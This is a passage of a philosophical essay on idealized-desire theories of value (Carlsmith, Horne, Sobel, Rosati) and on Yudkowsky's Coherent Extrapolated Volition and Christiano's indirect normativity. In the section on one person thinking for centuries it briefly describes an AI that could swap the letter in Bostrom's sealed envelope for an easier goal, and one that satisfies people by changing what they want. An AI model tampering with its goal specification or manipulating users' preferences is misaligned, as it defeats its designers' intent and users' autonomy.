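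Versions of the idea are more than a century old. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, quotes Henry Sidgwick, who identified the desirable with what someone would desire if he had a "perfect forecast" of what getting it would be like. Richard Brandt developed the approach in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), which measures a person's good by her fully informed desires. Peter Railton turned the informed self into an adviser in 1986. Under his definition, discussed in Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), something is good for me if my fully informed self, considering my situation, would want me to want it. If a man is lost in Lisbon, a version of him who knew every street wouldn't want a map for himself, but would want the lost man to want one. Sobel notes that David Lewis, whose theory Bostrom uses to defend posthuman life, required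 the ideal judge to have a perfectly accurate imagination but not to know every fact.

### Correcting a mistake and changing what someone cares about

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives two easy cases. He is thirsty, but would no longer want to drink from a glass if he learned that it held poison. He would stop wanting to see a man hanged if he learned that the man was the defence attorney, not the accused. In both cases he can keep all his goals, because he was wrong only about how to achieve them. Carlsmith gives a similar example in Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a robot with no feelings.

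Carlsmith's other examples are harder. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows the money could save several lives, and he would give it away if he pictured those lives vividly. Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer, but wishes she didn't. Denny already has the facts, and Harriet has two conflicting desires. If we say the ideal Denny donates and the ideal Harriet has no malice, we assume that a vivid picture improves Denny's judgment and that Harriet's wish about her desire outranks the desire. Carlsmith suspects that idealizing subjectivism seems more attractive than it should because people mistake it for the correction of errors like Alfred's.

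If a machine stored its goal in one place, we could make it smarter without changing the goal. Carlsmith thinks human values are too tangled for that. Idealization is supposed to make them coherent, so we can't require it to leave them unchanged, and on this theory a person's values are whatever the process produces.

### Puppies or mirrors

Carlsmith's idealized self would need far more than a human brain to hold full information, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows Carlsmith his own ideal world, in which intricate patterns of light bounce between tiny, mirror-like machines. The machines compute something for which humans have no concept. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, and mentions abstract jazz. He thinks the short answer to whether it is conscious is no. The ordinary Joe can create this world or one full of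 happy puppies playing in the grass. Galaxy Joe warns him gravely that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake.

Joe has some reason to listen to Galaxy Joe, who grew out of him, knows everything he knows, and can presumably still recall what he saw in puppies. By Franklin-Hall's test for the dementia cases, that would suggest Galaxy Joe has revised his old view instead of merely losing it. Joe could also believe him the way a man who doesn't appreciate jazz can believe musical friends who tell him he is missing something. But those friends have human brains, and the man probably agrees with them about many other things. A process that rebuilds a brain on the scale of a galaxy could give it almost any values, and a Galaxy Joe who wanted paperclips might be just as sure of himself.

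Shemmer argues that what my informed self could reliably convey to me limits what it could reasonably want me to want. Galaxy Joe admits that he can't explain the mirrors, so by this standard he shouldn't want the ordinary Joe to want them. A small child should have a vaccination that nobody can explain to her, which may make the rule look too strict. But the vaccination makes her less likely to catch measles, whatever she comes to value, and if idealizing subjectivism is true, no such fact supports the mirrors. They are good for Joe only if galaxy Joe is the right judge of what is good for him, which is what Joe was trying to find out.

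### Insight or mind-hacking

Smaller changes raise the same doubt. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. In the thought experiment, he considers himself an altruist but learns that the novel would convert him too. It seems that a fully informed version of him would have read it. After reading it, he would say that it had shown him a better way to live, but before reading it he may regard it as brainwashing.

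He also imagines a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it come to regard that bliss as the highest good because it rewards their brains so strongly, though the reward is the same kind they get from travel, good food or love. Joe currently ranks other things above pleasure. If he tried the machine and changed his mind, he might have become an addict or discovered how good pleasure can be.

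In both cases, the process itself would produce his later approval, so we need some other way to tell insight from mind-hacking. One test is whether the process would have persuaded him of anything. If a pattern of pixels could convince Joe of any message, he has good reason not to look at it. But Carlsmith points out that people grow attached to whichever town they grow up in, and we don't usually call that brainwashing. The novel might also pass the test, since it may persuade him only because of what it says. A converted Joe might throw away badly argued egoist books, so he wouldn't approve of just anything, but the altruist would still think he had been corrupted.

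People usually object to persuasion that works for any message because it is unlikely to lead to the truth. An idealizing subjectivist can't use that objection here, because on her theory the truth about Joe's values depends on which process counts as ideal. She therefore needs some way to choose the process. Carlsmith considers choosing it by a standard that is privileged whatever Joe thinks, by Joe's actual attitudes, or by his idealized ones.

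### Why full information?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argues that most subjectivists have no good reason to demand full information, the obvious candidate for a privileged standard. People change the battery in a watch because a watch can show the wrong time. If the watch's reading made it that time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, improving someone's information makes sense if her desires are a guide to what is good for her, but not if they determine it. Subjectivists can reply that informed desires produce more believable verdicts, but Enoch thinks that adjusting a theory until it gives the answers we want is ad hoc. He allows that a subjectivist may have a better defence if she openly proposes to revise our ordinary idea of value.

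Sobel answers with an experiment to find out which ice cream someone likes best. The organizers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours and change the order in which she tastes them, so that she reacts to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste she used that morning. They can do this without believing that she has a correct favourite regardless of what she likes. The fact she has to get right is what each flavour is like. Sobel adds that a desire based on a false picture isn't really a desire for the thing as it is, so someone who thinks that desires make things good has her own reason to prefer informed ones. He also doubts that anyone who wanted to rig the results would appeal to an adviser whose wishes are so hard to discover. Enoch continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

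Sobel's defence supports only giving the ideal self an accurate view of the options. That works well for ice cream, and it may explain why Denny should picture the lives he could save, but it gives no reason to add empathy or a calm temper. It also doesn't help if two equally accurate routes lead to different desires, as Carlsmith thinks they might. In ordinary life, for example, a man might meet a woman who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency, move to Delaware with her and start reading Seneca. If he had met somebody else first, he might have ended up with other convictions. Every fully informed version of Joe might reach the same values, or the order in which he learned things might still matter.

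Carlsmith also draws on David Hume's idea that facts can tell people how to get what they want, but not what to want for its own sake. If some facts can't settle what to want for its own sake, it is hard to see why all of them would. Nobody would decide how to treat an ant by asking what it would want if it had full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith admits this worry is hazy, but asks what makes the human case different.

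### Can one judge appreciate every life?

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, discusses choices, such as between a religious life and a secular one, that would make someone into different people with different loves and hates. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, uses the example of a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness". Fully appreciating each life requires already being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that she would have no settled character from which to prefer either.

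Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also called the full-information approach "unworkable", though by 2009 he considered informed-desire theories the most plausible available. In one of his examples, an adviser who had tried out many of someone's possible first kisses couldn't experience the next one as a person who had never been kissed would. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of his argument on the website LessWrong, describes two ways to design the adviser. If she remembers each life, her memories will change what the next one is like. If she forgets each life before starting the next, her verdicts at different times may conflict, and someone will have to combine them.

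Norlin replies that Rosati never shows that such an adviser is impossible. He also points out that her argument applies only to theories that require the adviser to know everything about the options, not to those that require only as much as the person herself is capable of knowing. Murphy (1999) makes a similar point about the objections from Sobel and Rosati. But an adviser with human limits can't help much with the largest changes. If Colin spent ten years thinking about his future, he would understand the saxophone and the pub, but not the art he would make at 170.

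Rosati also argues that someone may not care what her idealized adviser wants. The adviser needs empathy to know how it feels to receive a tactless remark, and may then want things that mean nothing to a person without it. Norlin compares this to a woman who hates chocolate, who needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would like her to.

The contented killer's idealized self might feel for his victims and tell him to take the pacifist pill, if full information means knowing what their lives were like from the inside. The actual killer could then dismiss this idealized self as a soft-hearted stranger who had nothing to do with him. But *Against utilitarianism* summarizes a 2006 thesis by Anton Tupa, who thinks that a judge could assess a life flawlessly without adopting its point of view. If Tupa is right, the killer could know every fact about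 his victims and still want to kill them. Carlsmith accepts that an idealizing subjectivist must allow for some perfectly coherent agents with horrible values.

### Letting the present self choose

If no procedure is privileged, Joe could use the one he already favours. If he trusts himself most when he is calm, his ideal self will be calm. But he may have no settled view about procedures, and his answer might vary with the weather or his breakfast. This approach also leaves no way to correct his opinions about procedures. A man who is happy to stare at whirling pixels that will reprogram him seems to be making a mistake, but the approach makes it hard to say what the mistake is. And if Joe's favoured procedure led to the conclusion that he should give up something he loved, he might reasonably start to doubt the procedure.

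Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, also lets the present self make the final decision, but only after idealization. He imagines Greenie, who wants good health, close relationships and an interesting life, and cares passionately about the environment. One ideal version of her is a conservationist, another is a marine biologist, a third invests in green technology, and a fourth is a happy and fulfilled eco-terrorist. All of them are fully informed and coherent, but some can't stand each other. Horne denies that the version closest to the present Greenie has any special authority, because people idealize to correct their present errors.

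He considers letting the ideal selves vote. Suppose there are nine of them, with the following preferences.

| Ideal selves | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | blow up power stations | conservation | marine biology |
| 3 | conservation | marine biology | blow up power stations |
| 2 | marine biology | conservation | blow up power stations |

If the option with the most first choices wins, Greenie should blow up power stations. If each first choice earns two points and each second choice one, conservation wins with 12 points, against 8 for the bombs and 7 for marine biology. The answer depends on the voting rule and on how we decide that there are nine selves and not ninety. Horne is fairly confident that some voting rule could deal with the technical problems. His main objection is that no real person could work out the result, and that even if someone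 did, they might see no reason to care about it.

Horne prefers what he calls the trusteeship solution. The actual Greenie hypothetically looks over all her ideal selves and picks one, and she should do what that self would want her to do. That self acts as a trustee, using its own judgment on her behalf instead of taking orders from her. He thinks her imperfect self can fairly make this choice because every candidate is fully informed and rational. She might choose the self most like her, or she might look at the eco-terrorist and feel that this was what she had been looking for all along.

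Horne's proposal resembles what people do when they choose a role model, or turn down a job because they don't like who they would have to become. But it works only if the actual Greenie would make a definite choice. Horne accepts that the original problem would remain if her choice were indeterminate too. If she would pick the terrorist after watching news of an oil spill and the biologist after a week at the seaside, the theory gives us no way to decide which of them should advise her. Under the proposal, the people in the power station also count only if Greenie cares about them.

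### Letting the idealized self choose

If Greenie is to pick her judge as she would if she were wiser, somebody first has to specify what "wiser" means. Carlsmith compares this approach to choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. A person who went through certain procedures would recommend them, but that standard is too easy to meet. Someone who brainwashed Joe into wanting only paperclips could also make him grateful for the brainwashing.

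Extra checks only postpone the problem. Suppose what is good for Joe is whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years. Carlsmith asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies and a billion years, with further copies checking their work. Any stopping point seems arbitrary, because a longer process might have found a mistake that the shorter one missed.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay proposes that Joe improve himself in small steps, with each improved version of him choosing the next step. He could start by getting some sleep and reading more widely. The reader expects this to work well for obvious problems, but to lose its value once Joe has fixed them and has to decide which further changes would count as improvements. It could also take him from puppies to mirrors, much as the pills took Gandhi from peace to murder, if each step made the mirrors slightly more appealing.

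So we still have to choose a standpoint when we appeal to an idealized self. We judge from the initial standpoint if the present Joe picks the procedure, from the final one if galaxy Joe approves the procedure that produced him, and from the stepwise one if each improved Joe approves the next.

Which idealized version we trust matters less where the versions agree. Carlsmith doubts that many plausible idealized versions of him would want to eat bricks or torture cats, so those would be mistakes for him even if the versions disagreed about everything else. Likewise, if every plausible idealized version of the conscious uploads rejected a world with nobody left to feel anything, the uploads could rule it out without deciding which version to trust. They would still have no answer about Colin's music if half of his idealized versions loved it and the other half thought he should have stayed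 in the pub.

Someone might argue that Joe should defer to idealization anyway, because he gains if the procedures converge and loses nothing if they don't. Another reader replies that this is true only for people who are unsure what they value. Someone with firm convictions could give them up by deferring to a procedure that was no better than the alternatives.

### Deciding whom to trust

Carlsmith concludes that people must decide for themselves how far to trust their hypothetical selves. A friend of his was upset to think that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply refuse to follow that self. If the friend would become a Voldemort under certain conditions, that is one more fact about him, and he still has to choose how to respond to it.

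Carlsmith does find some imaginary advisers useful. One is a ghost of himself that has endless patience and can go anywhere in space and time, but is not much cleverer than he is. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He then imagines the ghost copying itself, altering its mind and founding a civilization. He trusts the early ghosts and still wishes the later ones well, but they become increasingly hard to understand. At some point he can no longer discover whether they have gone wrong by his values, and has to create an answer by deciding. He thinks subjectivists need something closer to existentialism, in which people make themselves through their choices.

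This fits the way people use advice, and it means that galaxy Joe's size alone doesn't settle the argument in his favor. But if no standard governs the choice, it is hard to see how Joe could choose badly, or why he should think carefully about it. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out answer, but suggests that such a choice at least differs from tossing a coin, because the person isn't indifferent between the options. That is true, but Daniel at 18 wasn't indifferent either. He would have picked the elders of his sect as his advisers, and might never have gone to dinner.

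Another reader of the essay objects that people can't choose between advisers from an independent position, because the influences they are choosing between have already shaped them. Joe prefers the early ghosts partly because they still resemble him. Carlsmith's conclusion therefore returns much of the authority to the self making the choice, who has better advice than before but can still ignore it. The contented killer can ignore it too. If an idealized self pities his victims, he can decide that it has gone soft and consult another.

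## Coherent extrapolated volition: extrapolating from present values

Carlsmith's readers can ignore their idealized selves' advice if they dislike it, but an AI powerful enough to reshape the world would affect everyone. Its designers would therefore have to decide in advance whose judgment it should follow. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that such an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. *Extrapolation* means working out what present people would want under those conditions.

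Yudkowsky's recurring character, Fred, wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would be disappointed to get box A, and he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is for box A but his *volition* is for box B.

### Fred's wish, clause by clause

The boxes illustrate "knew more" because Fred still wants a diamond and only his belief about where to find it changes. "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might realize, after thinking for another week, that three ropes and a teddy bear would be enough.

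The clause "were more the people we wished we were" can change what Fred wants as well as what he believes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. If he learned that such beings are only a myth of his people, he would still want to be free of hatred, and a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The clause would not change the contented killer because, unlike Fred, he does not wish he were different.

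"Had grown up farther together" means that the AI should extrapolate how people would change by arguing and living with each other, rather than the Fred who would emerge from years of thinking alone in a padded cell. Yudkowsky hopes to include the social pressures that make people kinder.

The remaining clauses concern what the AI does with the wishes it finds. If humanity's future depends on decisions that people haven't made yet, the AI should leave the options open. Where people disagree, it should consider how strongly and clearly they want something as well as how many want it, so a firm wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a faint, confused preference held by 60%. It should ignore any desire that Fred would not want counted. Humanity's extrapolated wishes may also change the procedure itself.

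### Spread, muddle and distance

Two of Yudkowsky's three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation are *spread* and *muddle*. Spread is unpredictability. If Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, extrapolating more carefully won't turn that into a definite wish. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Bykvist's example of a man who would prefer single life if he married, and marriage if he stayed single, is a case of muddle.

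*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present self. Fred would agree about box B as soon as someone told him where the diamond was, so the distance is short. Sparing Steve is at medium distance, because Fred might need a long education before that choice seemed obvious. At long distance, the present Fred would not understand the result at all.

The procedure tracks distance to meet the requirement of *anchoring*, which is that extrapolated values stay tied to present ones. An AI could work out what Fred would consider wise if he knew more and thought faster, then what that wiser Fred would consider wise, and so on. These steps resemble Gandhi's pills, but the AI, unlike the Gandhis, tracks the total distance from the starting point.

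But this measure doesn't cover the killer, because the first Gandhi understands him and still rejects him. The killer is neither easy to accept nor incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks that when one person helps another, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should settle the matter, because people are too fond of meddling in each other's lives. But he would let an AI act on some wishes that Fred now rejects. Distance then limits how far the AI may depart from Fred's present judgment, without giving Fred the final say.

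If spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky wants the AI to suspend the question, call a programmer or shut down in an orderly way rather than guess.

### Why the cheesecakes are safe

Our very remote future selves should have a strong power to warn us but only a weak power to command us. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but may not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake.

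An ordinary expected-value calculation would give a different result. Suppose that filling people's lives with cheesecake would lose them 20 points now but gain them 100 if the remote selves do prize it. With a 0.8 probability that they do, the expected gain is 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60, so by this calculation the AI should provide the cheesecake.

Part of the answer is that people can wait to bake until they understand whether cheesecake matters, and then fill their lives with it only if it does. The expected gain from waiting is 0.8 × (100 − 20) = 64, minus whatever they lose by the delay. They can't do this if somebody has destroyed every cheesecake and recipe. Waiting also helps only if they will eventually find out whether cheesecake matters.

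Yudkowsky would also reduce the force of a "do this" much faster with distance than that of a "don't do that". He gives no figures, but suppose the AI gives a remote command a tenth of its usual force and a remote warning nine-tenths. The expected benefit of filling lives with cheesecake falls from 80 to 8, which is less than the downside of 20. If losing cheesecake forever would be as bad as filling lives with it would be good, the expected loss falls only from 80 to 72, which easily justifies leaving the cheesecakes alone.

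Someone could try to get around the rule by rephrasing the command as a prohibition, such as "don't let a day pass without cheesecake". Yudkowsky can answer this because he counts the possible futures each demand rules out. If there are 100 possible futures, forbidding one leaves 99, while commanding one rules out the other 99. Forbidding every day without cheesecake rules out nearly all the futures people might choose, so it needs as much support as a command.

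When there are only two options, however, a warning against one is also a command to take the other. Galaxy Joe warned the ordinary Joe not to choose the puppies, and the only alternative was the mirrors. Similarly, if remote selves ruled out 99 of 100 futures one at a time, each warning might look modest, but together they would force people into the last one. The AI would therefore have to judge the warnings as a group.

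Obeying a warning can also require a large sacrifice. Yudkowsky wants extrapolation to reveal which of our normal practices would horrify us if we had grown morally, and his candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. Forgoing a cheesecake is a small sacrifice, but closing every school would change nearly everyone's life, so a parent today might reasonably ask for an explanation first.

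### A procedure that can rewrite itself

Yudkowsky intends the first version of the procedure to be temporary and to find out what humanity would want in its place, which might be a better method of extrapolation, a constitution, or no such system at all. The programmers therefore don't have to get everything right, but their first version has to be good enough to find this out. He compares the process to climbing a mountain, with the present self as the foothills.

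Being able to change the rules could weaken the extrapolation's tie to present values. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky worries that his rules about coherence and influence, which include giving remote selves more power to warn than to command, would make it too hard to adopt better rules. He would therefore include them in the first version only if they don't hinder improvements. A successor might then let remote selves command as easily as they warn, or measure distance from the previous version instead of from the people alive at the start. In the second case, each version could approve a slightly stranger successor, as the Gandhis did.

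So the first version has authority only over how its successor comes to power, unless some of its limits carry over. Yudkowsky guesses that the successor will contain a bill of rights, perhaps one that nobody can repeal. The first extrapolated generation would then have bound its descendants, much as the young Russian nobleman tried to bind his older self. Yudkowsky refuses to write such a list because he thinks if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

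Yudkowsky also considers a *Last Judge*, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would review the predicted outcome before anyone irrevocably started the AI, and could only approve or reject it. The initial standpoint could then be used to stop the process but not to steer it. But a judge from 1800, shown America in 2000, might have rejected it. Yudkowsky notes that even most abolitionists of the time would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and he is sure that something about a good future would horrify us too. The Last Judge would have to distinguish horror at the unfamiliar from horror at a real disaster, which is the same problem the procedure was meant to solve.

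If the judge said no, the programmers could try a different version. Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts, since a team that kept trying until it liked the answer would itself be choosing the answer.

He doesn't think the result would have moral authority even if it passed, and he would feel no obligation to change his mind if he disagreed with it. He compares the AI's help to emergency first aid, and hopes that people will eventually be wise enough to vote directly on their future. The extrapolated wishes would guide the AI's actions, but people would still have to work out for themselves what was right.

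### One person thinking for centuries

This general approach is called indirect normativity: designers specify an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). The AI researcher Christiano tried to make such a specification precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), and Bostrom outlines his attempt in *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose we had an exact mathematical description of one person's brain and of a virtual environment containing a computer with as much memory and processing power as the person wanted. We could then define the AI's utility function as whatever that brain would eventually produce after interacting with the environment.

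U would be a definite mathematical object even if nobody could ever calculate it, and the AI could act on its best guesses. Bostrom gives a general formula for an AI that is still learning its values. In slightly simplified notation, it chooses the action y with the highest value of

Σ<sub>w</sub> P(w | E, y) × Σ<sub>U</sub> P(U is the right function | w) × U(w)

Here E is the AI's evidence, and each w is a way the world might turn out. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that the person would want an old forest preserved and a 40% chance that he would want a city there. The right choice scores 100 and the wrong one 0. Building the city now has an expected score of 40, and protecting the forest permanently has one of 60. If the delay lowers the score by 5, waiting until the AI knows the answer scores 95, so the AI should wait.

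Designers would also have to specify which moment the AI should look to for the answer. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to realize the values described in a sealed envelope. If the goal refers to the envelope without fixing a time, the AI might replace the letter inside with one that is easier to satisfy. Similarly, an AI that had to satisfy whatever people wanted at any given moment could do so by changing what they wanted, as the recommender system did with Bob. Specifying the brain as it was on a particular day prevents this.

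But it fixes only the starting point. In Bostrom's outline, nothing reduces the deliberator's influence as he becomes harder for his first self to understand. If he spends the first century studying ethics and the second becoming obsessed with patterns of light, U will reflect the obsession. He could guard against this by leaving notes for himself or stopping early, but the person he has become by the end decides what U is. Yudkowsky's version would at least give little weight to his final instructions if his first self could make no sense of them.

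Christiano said his scheme was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution.

The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) argues that the precision of the simulated-brain proposal hides moral choices. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at thinking, which is a reason to leave it out of the simulation. But people who had never been hungry might have less sympathy for those who are. The designers also have to decide how long the simulation should run and whose brain to use. They may find these questions harder than the moral ones they were trying to avoid, because nobody has a reliable intuition about whether a person should reflect for 300 years or 400. The post leans towards Yudkowsky's proposal, partly because it is more democratic.

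### Would the wishes agree?

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect some agreement. People often disagree because they have different beliefs about the facts or haven't found the best solution to a shared problem. Hatred also tends to cancel out, since each side in a feud wants the other to lose. People like Gandhi and Martin Luther King want everyone to do well, so their wishes can add together. But hatred cancels out only if both sides have similar strength. If most of humanity hated a small minority, the minority's resentment would do little to balance it.

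Extrapolating further might also make people's values diverge. Armstrong (2014), in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, points out that a Marxist, a libertarian and a fundamentalist Christian may treat their neighbours much the same. They differ more about how to vote, and most about what they would do with complete power over the universe. Who each wishes to be may depend heavily on these grand ideals. Armstrong therefore suggests first finding a coherent set of present wishes, then extrapolating from it.

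A reply that appears to be Yudkowsky's says that the AI would extrapolate how people would choose between concrete situations they might live through, with accurate expectations about what would happen, rather than how the Christian would argue after simply being told that God doesn't exist. This might make slogans matter less, but people could still want to live in very different worlds. Armstrong's order, which reconciles people before extrapolating, is also not always better. Two people fighting over box A because they think it holds a diamond would have no coherent wish at first, but they might agree to share the diamond once they knew it was in box B. Extrapolating first seems better when people disagree about facts like this, while reconciling them first seems better when they disagree about ideals.

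One of Armstrong's readers proposes a stricter rule, under which the AI acts only on the values that people's present and extrapolated selves share. If Fred wants Steve dead and the extrapolated Fred doesn't, the AI leaves Steve alone. But if present people wanted to keep chimpanzees in cages and their extrapolated selves wanted to free them, the AI would leave them caged.

LessWrong's reference entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, last edited in April 2026, still lists two main problems with the proposal: it would be very difficult to build, and human values may not converge. The entry also quotes Yudkowsky's clarification that "coherent" describes which wishes the AI may act on and doesn't assume that people's wishes agree. If they agree on very little, the AI should do very little. That is safer than forcing a compromise, but it leaves most disputes unresolved.

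### The forager and the mathematician

Another objection applies even when only one person's values are extrapolated. The LessWrong post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes a hypothetical hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief. With a different education, he might have become a vegetarian mathematician who cares about whether a pattern on a grid eventually dies out. It seems absurd to tell him that he really wanted to study the grid all along. According to the post, there is no single set of things he really wants, because his wants depend on his circumstances.

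A reader replies that the extrapolated self doesn't have to recommend its own tastes. Someone who enjoyed a film may advise a friend to see it without wanting to see it again. In the same way, the mathematician could advise the forager on how to hunt safely and when to make peace with a rival. Railton similarly distinguishes wanting a map from wanting the lost man to want one.

The reply works well when the mathematician and the forager agree about what makes a hunter's life go well, but less well if the mathematician has come to think that killing animals is wrong. He may then advise the forager to stop hunting, which the forager may find as strange as studying the grid. On Yudkowsky's scale, a warning that the river is poisoned is at short distance, giving up meat might be at medium distance, and spending a life on the grid is probably at long distance. Yudkowsky also imagines Fred as a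 hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and observes that Fred would object to an AI filling the solar system with paperclips even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

Another reader suggests that people could design a paradise for dogs, who wouldn't complain about it afterwards. A third replies that not complaining about something afterwards is different from choosing it willingly. If the forager wakes up as a contented mathematician, his contentment is a bootstrapped endorsement, produced by the same change it endorses.

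### Who counts at the start

The procedure also needs an initial list of people to extrapolate. Yudkowsky includes all living humans and lets their extrapolated wishes decide whether to add others, such as chimpanzees. He argues for this by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are technically brilliant but afraid of their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew building the same AI. They couldn't persuade him to include only Muslims, so they would advise him to include everyone, which gives them a reason to do the same.

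This argument explains well why a programmer shouldn't favour his own group. It protects less well anyone who could never be a programmer, such as a chimpanzee or a person born 200 years from now, because they depend on the people on the list caring about them.

The people whose wishes are extrapolated might also vote to exclude some of the group. Yudkowsky admits that if 80% of humanity had selfish extrapolated wishes, they might exclude the other 20%, or allow anyone with enough computing power to create conscious beings and torture them. If the programmers had started with only the kinder 20%, the result might have protected those beings. In either case, the group in charge might approve of the rule that put it there.

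He rejects giving wiser and kinder people more weight, because whoever defined wisdom and kindness would indirectly take control. He also rejects starting with an AI that gives every individual their own wish. A collective procedure could later choose that arrangement, but individually extrapolated wishes could not rewrite the whole process, so any mistake the programmers made in the rules for how those wishes interact would be permanent. The arrangement could also go badly for infants, because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, and extrapolating only what is in her mind might produce an enormously capable infant.

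Whom to include would matter less if very different people's extrapolated wishes turned out to be acceptable. "Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad", an April 2026 post by habryka listed on LessWrong, defends a version of this idea. Roger Dearnaley's post of December 2025 instead proposes grounding an AI's values in evolutionary psychology, as an alternative to CEV. That would reduce the influence of any one person's starting values, but somebody would still have to decide which evolved drives the AI should serve, and those drives may include Fred's hatred of Steve.

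## Our ancestors and us: should a generation guard humanity's values against drift?

Yudkowsky's AI would extrapolate from the wishes of whoever was alive when somebody switched it on. 12,000 years ago, those would have been the wishes of foragers, and in 1300 mostly those of farmers. A forager used to a band of a few dozen people might have found it degrading to kneel to a lord. A medieval farmer might have been horrified by a modern city, where people mock God and couples decide not to have children.

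We and our ancestors could each be horrified by the other's values. In the introduction to *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson says that modern readers would shudder at their farming ancestors' attitudes to slavery, war and marriage, and at many foragers' habits. Gwern's *Narrowing Circle* lists things that people used to take more seriously, including graves and family estates, so our ancestors might think us callous as well as wicked.

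These changes haven't all gone in one direction. Hanson thinks wealth has partly returned people to forager ways, with more travel, leisure and democracy, and less war and religion. Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, reports the idea that we are now farmers at work, where we obey bosses, and foragers at home. A forager might therefore have disliked the farmers' world more than ours, although ours came later.

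Much of this was *value drift*, a change in people's values that nobody chose as such. Our ancestors could hardly have planned to prevent it. Blackford points out that before the seventeenth century, few people anywhere imagined that science and technology might reshape society, so most had little reason to ask what sort of future they wanted.

### What our gladness proves

Most of us are glad that no earlier generation managed to make its values permanent, but this doesn't show that we shouldn't make ours permanent. If the farmers of 1300 had succeeded, their descendants would now share their values and be grateful to them. Our gladness is a bootstrapped endorsement, which by itself reflects only the final standpoint. We can also consistently welcome the changes that produced us and resist the next ones, as Gandhi could with his pills.

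Gwern describes an argument that gives later generations even more authority. If concern for others keeps spreading to more creatures, people who want posterity to think well of them should give up meat now. This may be a good reason to predict what our descendants will think, but it isn't a reason to agree with them. If we foresaw that they would enjoy public executions, we wouldn't start holding them ourselves.

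A better argument against fixing values, and one that doesn't rely on our approval, is that a generation rarely has one set of values to guard, and those with the power to guard values are often those who benefit from them. In 1381, English rebels demanded an end to serfdom. Anyone who had fixed England's values the year before would have fixed the lords' values, against the wishes of people who had to live under them.

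The past also gives us some reason for modesty. Suppose foragers, farmers and city dwellers gave three incompatible answers to the same moral question, each with complete confidence. At most one answer can be right, so at least two groups were confident and wrong. This argument assumes that there is a right answer, or at least one that all three would accept after enough thought, but it doesn't assume that the latest answer is right. If there is no such answer, the farmers weren't mistaken, even though other values replaced theirs.

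### How far people foresee their own changes

A society's values can change a great deal within one lifetime. Gallup polls found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Some people changed their minds, and younger people with different views replaced those who died. This replacement can change a society's values even if no adult changes their mind.

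Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, tested whether people expect their own values to change. They asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 to rate the importance of ten values, such as security, success and pleasure. Some then answered again as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they thought they would ten years later. This let them compare, for example, the predictions of 40-year-olds with the memories of 50-year-olds, since both described the decade between 40 and 50. People predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap was smaller among older people but remained among those over 50.

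In another of their studies, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band perform in ten years' time. Others would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years before perform that week. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the second group knew things the first couldn't, such as how bad the band's later albums were.

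He also objects to the main measure. Suppose a man is sure that in ten years he will rate the importance of tradition either two points higher or two points lower, and thinks both equally likely. His best single guess is his present score, so the researchers would record that he expects no change. The researchers did ask another group directly how much they had changed or would change "as a person", and found the same gap, but they didn't repeat this check for values.

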